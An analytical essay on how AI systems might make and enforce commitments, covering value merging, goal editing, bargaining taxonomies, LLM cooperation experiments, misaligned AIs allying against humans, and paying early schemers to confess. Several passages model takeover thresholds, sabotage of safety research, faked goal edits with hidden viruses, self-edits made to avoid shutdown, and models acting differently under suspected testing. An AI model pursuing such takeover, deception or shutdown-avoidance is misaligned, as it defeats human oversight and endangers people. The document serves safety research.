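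A conditional program can prevent this war. The strong country's program admits inspectors only if the first country's program is bound to accept 0.3 of the territory and leave the weak point alone. Both countries then get 0.1 more than they would from fighting. The first country's interests have not changed, since it would still gain by attacking the weak point. The program has to change both information and enforcement, because inspections without a binding promise would expose the weak point, and a binding treaty without proof of strength would not persuade the first country to offer more.

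DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players with devices of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome in which each expects at least what it would get if the others punished it. They treat this as an upper limit on how well transparent agents could cooperate. Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with identical code, so a single extra space in a copy would prevent cooperation. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore build on later work in which programs respond to each other's behaviour.

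### Merging two systems into one

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares AI systems with companies. Two companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble with managers and staff who have aims of their own. Two AI systems could merge without that trouble by building a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and then giving it all their information and assets. They would need to check its goals only once, while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what code an existing system is running.

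Value merging of this kind also removes the temptation to betray. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a successor that gives equal weight to both systems' goals values mutual cooperation at 3, betrayal by only one side at 2.5 and mutual betrayal at 1. These values are the shared part of Kalai and Kalai's split, so the merger removes the opposed part completely. Both systems also do better by their original goals, since each gets 3 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual betrayal.

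For the two original systems, the merger is a commitment, because they give up the power to do anything else. It is also a change of interests, because the merged system that makes the later decisions has only one set of goals. We cannot say how much of the resulting peace is due to each, because the same act produced both.

The handover could still fail if one system transferred its assets first and its partner then kept its own. The builders could prevent this by programming the successor to serve only the first system's goals if the second did not hand over its share. Dai also considers minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. The members of a group could all adopt the same combined goals, perhaps with a trusted outsider to check that they had done so. But when only two such groups remained, there might be no outsider left. Even a plan to make everyone want the same thing may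 therefore need enforcement at the start.

A merger can also bind partners who disagree only about the facts. MIRI, an AI research institute, describes work by Andrew Critch on how a jointly built machine should treat two owners with different beliefs. If no other arrangement would look better to one owner without looking worse to the other, the machine gives more weight over time to the owner who predicts events better. Suppose the engineer and the nurse build such a machine with equal weights, and it observes something that the engineer thought 80 percent likely and the nurse thought 20 percent likely. The weights then become 80 and 20. Each would accept this rule in advance, because each expects to predict better. The nurse might later want his old weight back even though he and the engineer still share the same goal, so the machine prevents a commitment problem that doesn't come from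 conflicting goals.

Real AI systems may have no utility functions to average. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* argues that AI systems without explicit utility functions are not much better placed to merge than people are. It also compares AI systems reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans.

One reply is that some systems will not need to merge. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a sequel to his 2019 post on easy coordination, Dai suggests that copies of one system, all serving the same person, could run large parts of an economy without an explicit utility function. Their interests would agree from the start, as long as each copy cared about that person's aims and not about its own survival.

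Another reply is that merging does not require averaging. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from 2026, does not assume that AI systems maximise utility. It expects them to bargain over, among other things, the specification for a successor that they train together, which is a document describing how the successor should behave. This picture of a merger is more realistic, but it gives up some of the advantage Dai saw in building a new system, because the parties could read the document but would have no simple way to check that training had produced what it described.

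### Editing goals to earn trust

An AI system could also change its own goals without merging. Miller and colleagues describe a system that wants only to make paperclips and realises that its programmers may turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they probably know this. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. This serves its old goal, because it will make more paperclips if it keeps running than if it is turned off.

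Miller and colleagues think a system will usually edit its goals only if it expects the change to serve its current goals, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. The last condition makes goal editing depend on transparency.

Suppose a system in the prisoner's dilemma edits its goals so that breaking a promise feels as bad as losing 3 units of payoff. For this and the other mechanisms, the table shows how the system making the choice would value keeping or breaking a deal with a partner who is willing to keep it.

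| Arrangement | Keep the deal | Break the deal |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 3 | 5 |
| The partner can read the system's code | 3 | 5 |
| A court fines traitors 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The system dislikes betrayal as much as losing 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Each submits a conditional program | 3 | 1 |
| The two merge with equal weights | 3 | 2.5 |

Fining a system for betrayal and editing it to dislike betrayal have the same effect on its choice. We call the fine enforcement because it comes from outside, and the dislike an interest because it is part of what the system wants. An observer who saw only that the system kept its word could not tell which was the reason. If the court closed, the system that feared a fine would betray its partner, while the edited system would still keep the deal.

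A system's decision to edit its goals is a commitment, and the system may be tempted to fake it. Judged by its old goals, it does better if others wrongly believe it has changed than if it really changes. It might also make a real edit but hide a virus that later restores the old goals. Miller and colleagues point out that the edited system would not want its old goals back, so it would use resources to search for any virus its past self had left. Its partners would also worry about a hidden virus and trust the system less.

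Goal editing can also weaken older ways of keeping promises. Miller and colleagues argue that a traitor that can regain trust by editing itself has less to lose from a bad reputation. In the repeated coalition with δ at 0.5, a traitor would lose future cooperation worth 2, just enough to outweigh the temptation. If it could win back its partners' trust after one bad period, it would lose only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the coalition would fail.

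A system that has edited its goals once may edit them again. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by both adopting a goal that gives equal weight to each product. They then meet a powerful third system that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave them with 50 paperclips and 50 thumbtacks, while joining the third system would produce 120 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared goals, war is worth 50 and joining is worth 60, so both choose to join, even though the first system originally wanted only paperclips and will now hate them.

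The AI could have protected itself by adding a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original goals. But partners who gave something up in exchange for its new goals want assurance that it will keep them, so they will look closely at what changes such a rule allows.

Miller and colleagues also expect fierce competition to push AI systems towards nearly identical goals, centred on survival and on influencing each other. Each system would want its own survival, so they would be more like rivals, as Francis and Charles were, than like a team.

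### Is bargaining or enforcement the larger obstacle?

Two systems that could merge perfectly would still have to agree on how much weight to give each one's goals. In response to Dai's 2019 post, one reader argued that deciding how to share the gains is a big obstacle to human cooperation and would be one for AI systems too. Dai replied that enforcing deals usually seems harder. In large companies, for example, people shirk, build up their own power and avoid blame, and no one can enforce an agreement to stop. Universities reward academics more for publishing papers than for working on the most important problems, because an agreement about papers is easier to enforce.

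The reader gave children fighting over a toy, a couple arguing about the dishes, and war as examples of failed bargaining, but then doubted the last example, because if both sides knew who was likely to win, they could settle on those terms and avoid the costs of fighting. Dai replied, as Powell does about lotteries, that such a settlement would also need to be enforced. If country A had a 90 percent chance of conquering country B, the two could roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting. But A could still go to war after losing the roll, so B would face a 99 percent chance of conquest.

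Neither of them tried to count how often each obstacle is decisive, and it is not clear that anyone could. Even shirking happens only when enforcement is lacking and the employee would rather be doing something else.

An earlier contributor to these discussions proposed that every conflict can be divided into bargaining, which is choosing among efficient outcomes, and enforcement, which is reaching the chosen outcome without cheating. This division works well for some of the cases in earlier sections. Hume's farmers had no real dispute over terms and failed for lack of enforcement. The two firms choosing a standard disagreed only about which deal to make, and once they agreed, neither had a reason to cheat.

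The two parts are harder to separate for the two lords, because the strength of enforcement determines which bargains are possible. The declining lord needs at least 1.5 from any deal, and the rising lord at least 0.3. With perfect enforcement, they could bargain over any deal that gave the declining lord between 1.5 and 1.7. With no enforcement, he can count on at most 1.3, so they have nothing to bargain over. If a court could fine the rising lord 0.25 for breaking the pact, the declining lord could count on up to 1.55, so they could bargain over deals that gave him between 1.5 and 1.55.

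If two AI systems merge into a single successor, their agreement becomes much easier to enforce, but they must still bargain over how much weight the successor gives each system's goals. Choosing the weights can be difficult even for systems that know each other perfectly. Suppose they are sharing 100 units of energy, and each values every additional unit as much as the last. A successor that gives the first system's goals a weight of 0.51 and the second's 0.49 will devote all 100 units to the first system's goals. No pair of weights reliably produces a 60–40 split. The systems could instead draw lots for the weights, with a 60 percent chance of favouring the first, or write the split into the successor's instructions.

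The stag hunters' failure fits neither part, because they have no dispute over terms and no temptation to cheat. Calling it a bargaining failure would make "bargaining" cover any case in which people fail to settle on the same plan.

### A taxonomy that keeps miscoordination apart

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a series of essays that includes Clifton's, offers a finer classification. It calls a conflict costly if all the parties would have preferred some other outcome. According to Clifton, rational agents end up in a costly conflict mainly because they cannot or will not disclose private information, cannot credibly commit to peace, or miscoordinate. A longer version of the list adds some less likely causes, such as an indivisible prize that the parties cannot allocate by lottery. Clifton considers the list complete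 except for a few implausible cases.

The series separately treats what it calls conflict-prone preferences, which include spite, a taste for risk, and a wish to keep punishing anyone who rejects one's preferred settlement. In extreme cases, no peaceful outcome would suit everyone, so the conflict is not costly in Clifton's sense. Milder forms leave fewer peaceful outcomes that the parties prefer to fighting, which makes the other causes of conflict more dangerous.

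The taxonomy is particularly useful for separating miscoordination from an inability to commit, because the two need different remedies. Stronger promises help the farmers but can leave two stubborn negotiators worse off. The taxonomy also shows that an AI system that can commit perfectly could still end up in a war that nobody wanted.

But it doesn't separate enforcement from ordinary conflicts of interest. Clifton's standard example of an inability to commit is the prisoner's dilemma, so that category includes both the temptation to defect and the lack of enforcement, as Powell's definition does. The category of conflict-prone preferences doesn't cover ordinary conflicts of interest, because Hume's early farmer is neither spiteful nor unforgiving and only wants to save himself a day's work.

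Even spite cannot be cleanly separated from commitment problems. In Fearon's example, two people have $100 to divide, and each loses $20 if they fight. Suppose they split the money equally, but one of them could then attack by surprise with a 60 percent chance of winning it all. He would expect $60 − $20 = $40 from attacking, less than the $50 he already has, so he doesn't attack. Now suppose he also counts every dollar the other person ends up with as a 50-cent loss to himself.

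| | What he gets | What the other gets | Value to him with spite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight at once, with even odds | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Keep the equal split | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Agree to the split, then attack | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Both people still prefer the equal split to an immediate fight, but he will now break the agreement if he can. Spite has created a commitment problem that a binding promise would solve. The taxonomy could correctly list this failure under either his preferences or his inability to commit.

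Clifton notices a similar overlap in unforgiving agents. Two such agents that want different settlements will behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit.

### Commitments that clash

Tools that solve a commitment problem can also make agreement impossible. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before they learn that the demands are incompatible.

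This can happen even when both systems choose sensibly. Suppose each can demand 60 or 40 and gets what it demands, unless both demand 60, in which case both get nothing. Demanding 60 is better on average if the chance that the other demands 60 is below one-third. Two systems that both think the chance is 20 percent will therefore both demand 60 and get nothing. More credible commitments would not help, because the demands are already completely credible. Editing goals would carry the same risk. Miller and colleagues describe negotiators who give themselves an intense dislike of receiving less than 80 percent of the money, and note that two such negotiators would fail to reach any deal.

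*A high-level model of AI bargaining* counts changes to a system's values as commitments. It also allows systems to commit gradually, for example by first ruling out any share below half, then choosing a full strategy once they know more about each other. But a system that waits may find that the other has already locked in a high demand, so it may refuse to look at the other's commitments until it has made its own. If both do this, neither learns of a clash between their demands in time to avoid it.

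Clifton suggests that systems could make layers of conditional commitments, so that if their first demands are incompatible, they move on to another round of bargaining. The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on a related idea it calls safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two systems might make the same demands as before but agree that if those demands clash, they will simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one. This adds enforcement without changing their interests.

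A surrogate goal works by changing interests. A system builds a successor that also cares about something harmless, such as whether anyone simulates clouds, and that gives in to threats to simulate clouds as readily as to threats against what the original system values. An extortionist may then threaten to simulate clouds. If the threat fails and the extortionist carries it out, the original system loses nothing it cared about.

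*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* shows that, under certain conditions, systems pursuing their own interests will choose strategies that rule out the worst conflicts, even if they never agree on a fair split. For example, if two powers would each rather give in to any demand than be annihilated, they will avoid annihilation. The conditions include assumptions about each system's beliefs, and the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the systems must also be able to verify how the others would have acted in other circumstances. Otherwise, a system might fear that its willingness to limit the damage would encourage others to demand more.

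The systems may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements. Two systems that both prefer simulating a war to fighting one could still disagree about which simulation to use, and they would have to bargain over that as well.

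## What should be asked about AI coalitions instead?

Even if a historian could show that reliable enforcement would have saved 55 percent of failed human coalitions, a developer deciding whether to let AI systems sign binding contracts with one another would not know how many AI coalitions the contracts would save. The 55 percent depends on how strongly past partners were tempted to cheat, and AI systems may face stronger or weaker temptations. It also doesn't account for humans, who could use the same contracts to hire some AI systems away from their coalitions.

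The developer would do better to ask four other questions:

- Do the members have a joint gain at every stage, including after the coalition has succeeded?
- How far will their interests diverge, and can they foresee it?
- At that degree of divergence, by how much would a particular commitment tool raise the coalition's chance of survival?
- Who else can use the tool, including humans who might offer a member a better deal?

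### How much a commitment tool adds

Let d be the degree of divergence, measured by the temptation to break the deal. The gain from a tool is then

gain(d) = P(survival with the tool, given d) − P(survival without it, given d)

Both probabilities are for coalitions with the same d, so nobody has to divide the blame for any failure.

The tool probably helps most when temptation is moderate. Suppose each member values its future dealings with the others at 2, and the tool adds a penalty of 3. A coalition with a temptation of 1 holds with or without the tool, one with a temptation of 4 holds only with it, and one with a temptation of 7 fails either way, because 2 + 3 is only 5. Real coalitions are less predictable, so the invented survival rates below follow the same pattern more loosely.

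| Temptation | Survive without the tool | Survive with the tool | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| Medium | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| Large | 5% | 15% | 10 |

The average gain depends on how common each level of temptation is.

| Share with small, medium and large temptations | Survive without the tool | Survive with the tool | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past coalitions: 30%, 50%, 20% | 48% | 71.5% | 23.5 |
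| AI coalitions, if mostly calm: 60%, 20%, 20% | 63% | 76% | 13 |
| AI coalitions, if mostly strained: 10%, 30%, 60% | 24% | 42.5% | 18.5 |

A historian could correctly report that the tool added an average of 23.5 points in past coalitions, but that figure would be too high for either group of AI coalitions. It would be too low if every AI coalition faced a medium temptation, because the tool would then add 40 points. So even someone who knew that AI systems' interests diverge more than people's do would not know whether to raise or lower the historical average.

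The tool may also change which coalitions form, as reliable courts might. If AI coalitions were mostly calm before the tool and mostly strained after it, their survival rate would fall from 63 to 42.5 percent, even though the tool helps coalitions survive at every level of temptation.

### What experiments with language models have measured

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to estimating these gains. They had six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play four games in which selfish players end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. They then added various tools and measured the models' payoffs on a scale from 0 percent (everyone defects) to 100 percent (everyone cooperates).

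| Tool | All six models equally common | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past play | 23–32% | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| A contract that sets payments for particular actions | 80% | 100% |

In theory, each of these tools can sustain full cooperation, so we could not have predicted such large differences between them from theory. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more gradually replaced the others. Repeated play adds 52 points in the original population and 97 in the later one, although the games are the same. An average gain may therefore not carry over even from one group of language models to another.

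These figures measure payoffs, not whether a coalition survived. Each game had a fixed set of payoffs, so the figures don't show how the gain changes with temptation. The models also had to propose contracts and mediators and vote on them, so a low score could result from either a bad proposal or a weak tool.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied groups of five. Each player receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by 60 percent before the players share it equally. A player gets back only 0.32 of each token it contributes, so it earns the most by contributing nothing. In some versions, a manager can spend tokens to fine players, who lose three tokens for each one the manager spends.

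In their most striking result, Grok 3 contributed in 16 percent of its turns without a manager and in 100 percent with one. The groups with a manager could also talk, but the baseline groups could not. In a separate experiment without managers, talking alone raised Grok's contribution rate from 4.5 to 95 percent, so most of the apparent effect of enforcement may come from conversation. The baselines are also unstable. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96 percent of turns in one experiment and 55.5 percent in another, under what appear to be the same conditions.

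Their mixed groups, each containing five of the six models, allow a fairer comparison because they could talk with or without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by only half a point in the group without Qwen Plus, but by 9 to 19.5 points in the groups that included it. The value of an enforcer thus depended on which models were in the group. Even this comparison is generous to the models, because Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation.

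Their managers also had their own interests. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen made private deals when the manager was unpaid, but every model except GPT-4o did when the job paid 5 tokens a round. Appointing an enforcer may give a coalition's members something new to compete for.

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study how language models sort themselves into groups. They ran 2,400 trials with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, and counted a grouping as stable if no model's output stated a preference for another group. With ordinary prompts, 41.8 percent of groupings were stable. Asking the models to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 percent, and a procedure for comparing coalitions raised it to 73.2 percent.

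But a stable grouping in this sense need not be a successful coalition. Guo and colleagues value a group by the best skills among its members, minus a coordination cost that rises with its size. In their worked example, two agents are worth 0.21 together, or about 0.10 each, while the same formula values each at about 0.3 alone. The agents gain nothing by joining, so the stable outcome is for them to stay apart. Guo and colleagues also assume that members share a group's value equally and that none can take more than its share. The experiment can therefore show whether models choose groups consistently, but not whether they would betray a group.

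Newer models do break agreements when they can earn more by doing so. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had models negotiate contracts as suppliers and customers. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol earned more than a cooperative benchmark program by defecting against a cooperative customer in up to 42 percent of games. They kept breaking contracts when the chance of being able to comply rose from 55 to 95 percent, so hard terms alone don't explain the defections. They also defended themselves, retaliating in at least 89.5 percent of the games where the other side gave them reason to.

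How often a model breaks its promises can change a great deal over time. In a public goods game in *When Agents Lie* (2026), a GPT model broke 97 percent of its commitments in the first round and 5 percent in the tenth. But in a game where diners split a bill, a Llama model broke at least 96 percent in every round. The rate can also fall without cooperation increasing, because a model can keep its promises by promising less.

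Other studies vary how different the players seem. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that models cooperate less in a prisoner's dilemma when the prompt stresses their differences instead of what they have in common, even though the payoffs are the same. *Human Values Matter* (2026) simulates a community of agents and, in one trial, removes benevolence from their values. An agent in that trial sends a gift to "strengthen" an alliance while planning attacks with someone else, and betrayal follows. This single illustrative case doesn't show how often such alliances fail.

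### Would misaligned AIs ally against humans?

An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that such systems would work together even if their goals also differed from one another's. Humans control resources that all of the systems want, so the systems would jointly gain from taking those resources. Once humans could no longer interfere, the systems could build a successor that pursues a weighted combination of their goals. In the meantime, they could negotiate with one another much faster than with people.

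The post compares humanity to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet each other much more often than either meets the tribe, so both soon know about the scheme. When the tribe offers one power its help, the other can make a better counter-offer, and the two end up dividing the tribe's land. The post also calls it plausible that very capable systems would cooperate without any communication, because each could expect the others to reason as it does, but its main argument doesn't depend on this.

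This argument depends on an assumption about enforcement. The post grants that the AI systems have different goals, but argues that they will overcome this because they, unlike humans, can check the goals of a shared successor. But they can't build the successor while humans are still watching them, so for a time after their victory they would have neither a common opponent nor a common successor, much like the three towns after the bandits were defeated. The post acknowledges that each system might then try to sabotage the successor in its own favour. It suggests that they could manage this as states manage treaties, or use cryptography to approve the successor only if it has the goals they agreed on.

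Suppose two AI systems could take resources worth 100 from humans, and each would get 50 if they merged. If striking the other system first, before the merger, were as profitable as in Fearon's model of two states, it would be worth 60, so each would be tempted to betray the other. People who expect AI coalitions to be fragile have this kind of situation in mind.

But the prospect of betrayal may not stop the coalition from forming. If both systems expect to fight on even terms after the victory and to lose 10 by fighting, each expects to end up with 50 − 10 = 40. If staying under human control is worth only 5 to each, and a failed takeover leaves them with nothing, they will join forces if the takeover has more than a 12.5 percent chance of success. The coalition would then fail only after it had done its harm. Spanish conquistadors fought one another in both Mexico and Peru, but this did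 not save the Aztec or the Inca empire.

The case for fragility requires both diverging goals and a temptation to defect that arises early enough for humans to benefit. It is more plausible if a single informer can ruin the plan. Suppose a takeover requires five AI systems, each with an independent 90 percent chance of staying loyal to the coalition. The chance that all five stay loyal is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. A commitment tool that raised each system's chance to 98 percent would raise the group's to about 90 percent. If the five were copies that always made the same choice, the group would hold together 90 percent of the time even without the tool.

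One reader of *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* expects two rival coalitions. AI systems that partly share human goals would gather around humanity, because those goals are also what they have most in common with one another. The rest would then unite against that coalition. The reader compares them to the Axis powers in the Second World War, which had little in common and would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won. This prediction depends mainly on how the goals of AI systems are distributed. If no system shares enough of humanity's goals, none will join the human side out of sympathy. Humans would also have to recognise which systems were on their side, and a misaligned system would have good reason to pretend that it was.

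The AI systems may also gain power at different speeds. Like the declining lord, a system that expects an ally to improve much faster may prefer to fight now. The difference in speed would matter less if the two could merge before the gap opened, which is another reason to ask when a commitment tool becomes available as well as how strong it is.

### Can humans make a better offer?

An AI system that could join a takeover may also be able to make a deal with humans. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein uses the bargaining theory of Fearon and Powell to ask how likely such deals are. He assumes that AI systems are about as powerful as humans and have goals that conflict with humanity's. As with Fearon's $100, fighting would destroy some of what is at stake, so conflicting goals alone do not explain a war.

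Goldstein nevertheless thinks war is fairly likely. The two sides may disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. AI systems may also grow stronger so quickly that humans cannot trust them to keep today's bargain. Some bargains can be unstable because they would themselves shift power. For example, an AI system would become weaker by accepting an off-switch and stronger by gaining the right to improve itself. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better and capping how fast they grow.

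Goldstein also worries that a war between humans and AI systems would be hard to limit. Human enemies have often spared each other's cities or not used gas, partly because both sides had cities and soldiers to protect. AI systems may have nothing equivalent. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but his example has the payoffs of a stag hunt, so the danger is miscoordination. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war, while a side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets only 0.3. Clear limits that both sides recognise would therefore help more than penalties. Goldstein proposes, among other things, giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica.

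Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that are too weak to take over alone. In its example, an AI company's misaligned system is quietly sabotaging safety research in March 2028. The company never finds out, and in December it deploys a more capable system that eventually takes over. The company might have prevented this by paying the earlier system to reveal its misalignment, stop the sabotage and help make its successor safe. Redwood Research describes this as a coalitional game in which the early system can side with humans or with the later system. Humans have an advantage because they already exist and can negotiate openly.

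Invented figures show when such a deal is possible. The table gives each party's chance of controlling the future.

| | Humans | Later AI | Early AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| The early AI helps humans | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Suppose humans and the early system both value a share of the future in proportion to its size. Humans would gain from the deal even if they gave the early system up to about 34 percent of what they then controlled. The smallest share the early system would accept depends on how much it trusts the promise and on whether the later system might share its goals.

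| Chance, in the early AI's view, that humans will pay | Later AI certainly has other goals | 10% chance that the later AI shares its goals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 44.4% |

In the bottom row, humans can offer enough to make the deal if the later system certainly has different goals, but the same weak promise isn't enough if that system has a 10 percent chance of sharing the early system's goals. One commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* points out that developers could make generations less likely to share goals by varying the training data between them. The commenter also argues that it would take very few resources to satisfy some systems, because they would have little use for more beyond a certain point.

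The main difficulty is making a company's offer credible to an AI system. The system cannot take the company to court, and by default it will not remember the negotiation. Humans also control most of what it sees, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* stresses, so it may have trouble telling a real offer from a test. Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would hold the payment and represent the system's interests. The company could pay the foundation immediately, and the trustees could release most of the money years later, when better tools might show whether the system had kept the agreement. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* prefers deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, which would make long-term promises less important.

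It is also unclear what AI systems want and whom a deal would bind. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked. In some versions, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than did the chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The chance to be heard may therefore have mattered more than the payment. A deal made with a model in one conversation also may not bind the same model in another.

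Transformer notes that if a company pays for evidence of past scheming, it could also lead a system to scheme so that it has something to sell. The law professor Peter Salib adds that confessing may be a bad bargain for the system, because its developers could respond by modifying it or keeping it out of use.

Still, as Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues, a regular payment gives a system something to lose. In the takeover example, obedience was worth 5 to each of the two AI systems and a takeover followed by a fight was worth 40, so each joined if the chance of success was above 12.5 percent. If humans paid the systems enough to raise the value of obedience to 25, they would join only if the chance was above 62.5 percent. The payment would raise this threshold without changing the systems' goals or making it harder for them to trust each other.

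Whether a new commitment tool favours AI coalitions depends partly on who can use it. A court could enforce a company's promise to pay an AI system, if the law allowed it, but no court would enforce an agreement between AI systems to overthrow the government. That gives humans an advantage. A system planning a takeover also has to trust partners who are willing to lie and break the law. Inspecting code or building a joint successor might favour the AI systems instead, since humans may not understand what they are being shown. People who think AI systems have as much reason to deal with humans as with each other are assuming that human promises are credible and the offer is large enough. Even if humans could meet both conditions, they might not, because a legislature or a company board might refuse to pay a machine that had plotted against it.

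### What human evidence can still contribute

Human history is more useful for finding out what strains a coalition than for estimating how many AI coalitions will fail. Leeds and Savun found that alliances are more likely to end early after a shift in power, so it makes sense to look for such shifts among AI systems, where they might take months instead of decades. But their finding gives no reason to expect the same 88 percent rise in risk. The formal conditions are easier to apply to AI systems. Powell's inequality about rising and declining powers applies to any two parties, human or not, that weigh gains and losses in the way he assumes.

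Dal Bó and Fréchette's data on repeated games are also useful because they show how cooperation changes with temptation and the chance of future dealings. Experimenters can run the same games with language models and compare the results. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) does this for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with some games ending at random and others after a known number of rounds. If models respond to these conditions much as people do, the human data become a better guide to how a tool's effect varies, though not to how often AI systems will face each level of temptation.

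An experiment on survival gains would have to change the temptation to defect without changing anything else. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 6, mutual defection pays 2, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 10 while the victim gets 0. It changes the stakes by multiplying all four payoffs by the same number. When the payoffs are a tenth as large, the temptation falls from 4 to 0.4, but so does the gain from mutual cooperation. An experimenter could instead change only the 10. Lowering it to 7 would reduce the temptation to 1, and raising it to 11.5 would increase the temptation to 5.5, while the gain from mutual cooperation stayed at 4.

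*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the temptation in more complicated games as the most a player could gain by departing from its announced action while everyone else keeps to theirs. In its version of the diners' game, an expensive dish gives 5 more units of enjoyment than a cheap one and adds 6 to a bill that everyone splits equally. A diner who has promised to order the cheap dish gains 5 − 6/3 = 3 by breaking the promise in a party of three, and 5 − 6/5 = 3.8 in a party of five. Nine models broke 56.6 percent of their promises across six games. But Shi and colleagues assigned the promises, so the models may not have treated them as their own.

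The experimenter could run each level of temptation with and without an automatic penalty, using the same models and letting them talk in both versions. The survival gain at each level would be the difference in how many coalitions last. In games with at least three players, one could receive an outside offer partway through, either from another player or from a human whose promise was equally binding. The game should also continue after the coalition wins its prize, because otherwise the three towns would count as a success.

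Such an experiment would still measure how models behave when someone else assigns their goals. Models also differ widely under the same instructions. In the games that Wyse and colleagues ran without contracts, models playing against copies of themselves broke between 1 percent (Haiku 4.5) and 94 percent (Qwen-3-30B) of their promises. An experimenter would therefore need to estimate the gain separately for each model, including new ones as they came out. Models might also behave differently if they suspected a test, and they have good reason to suspect one because developers often deceive them in tests.
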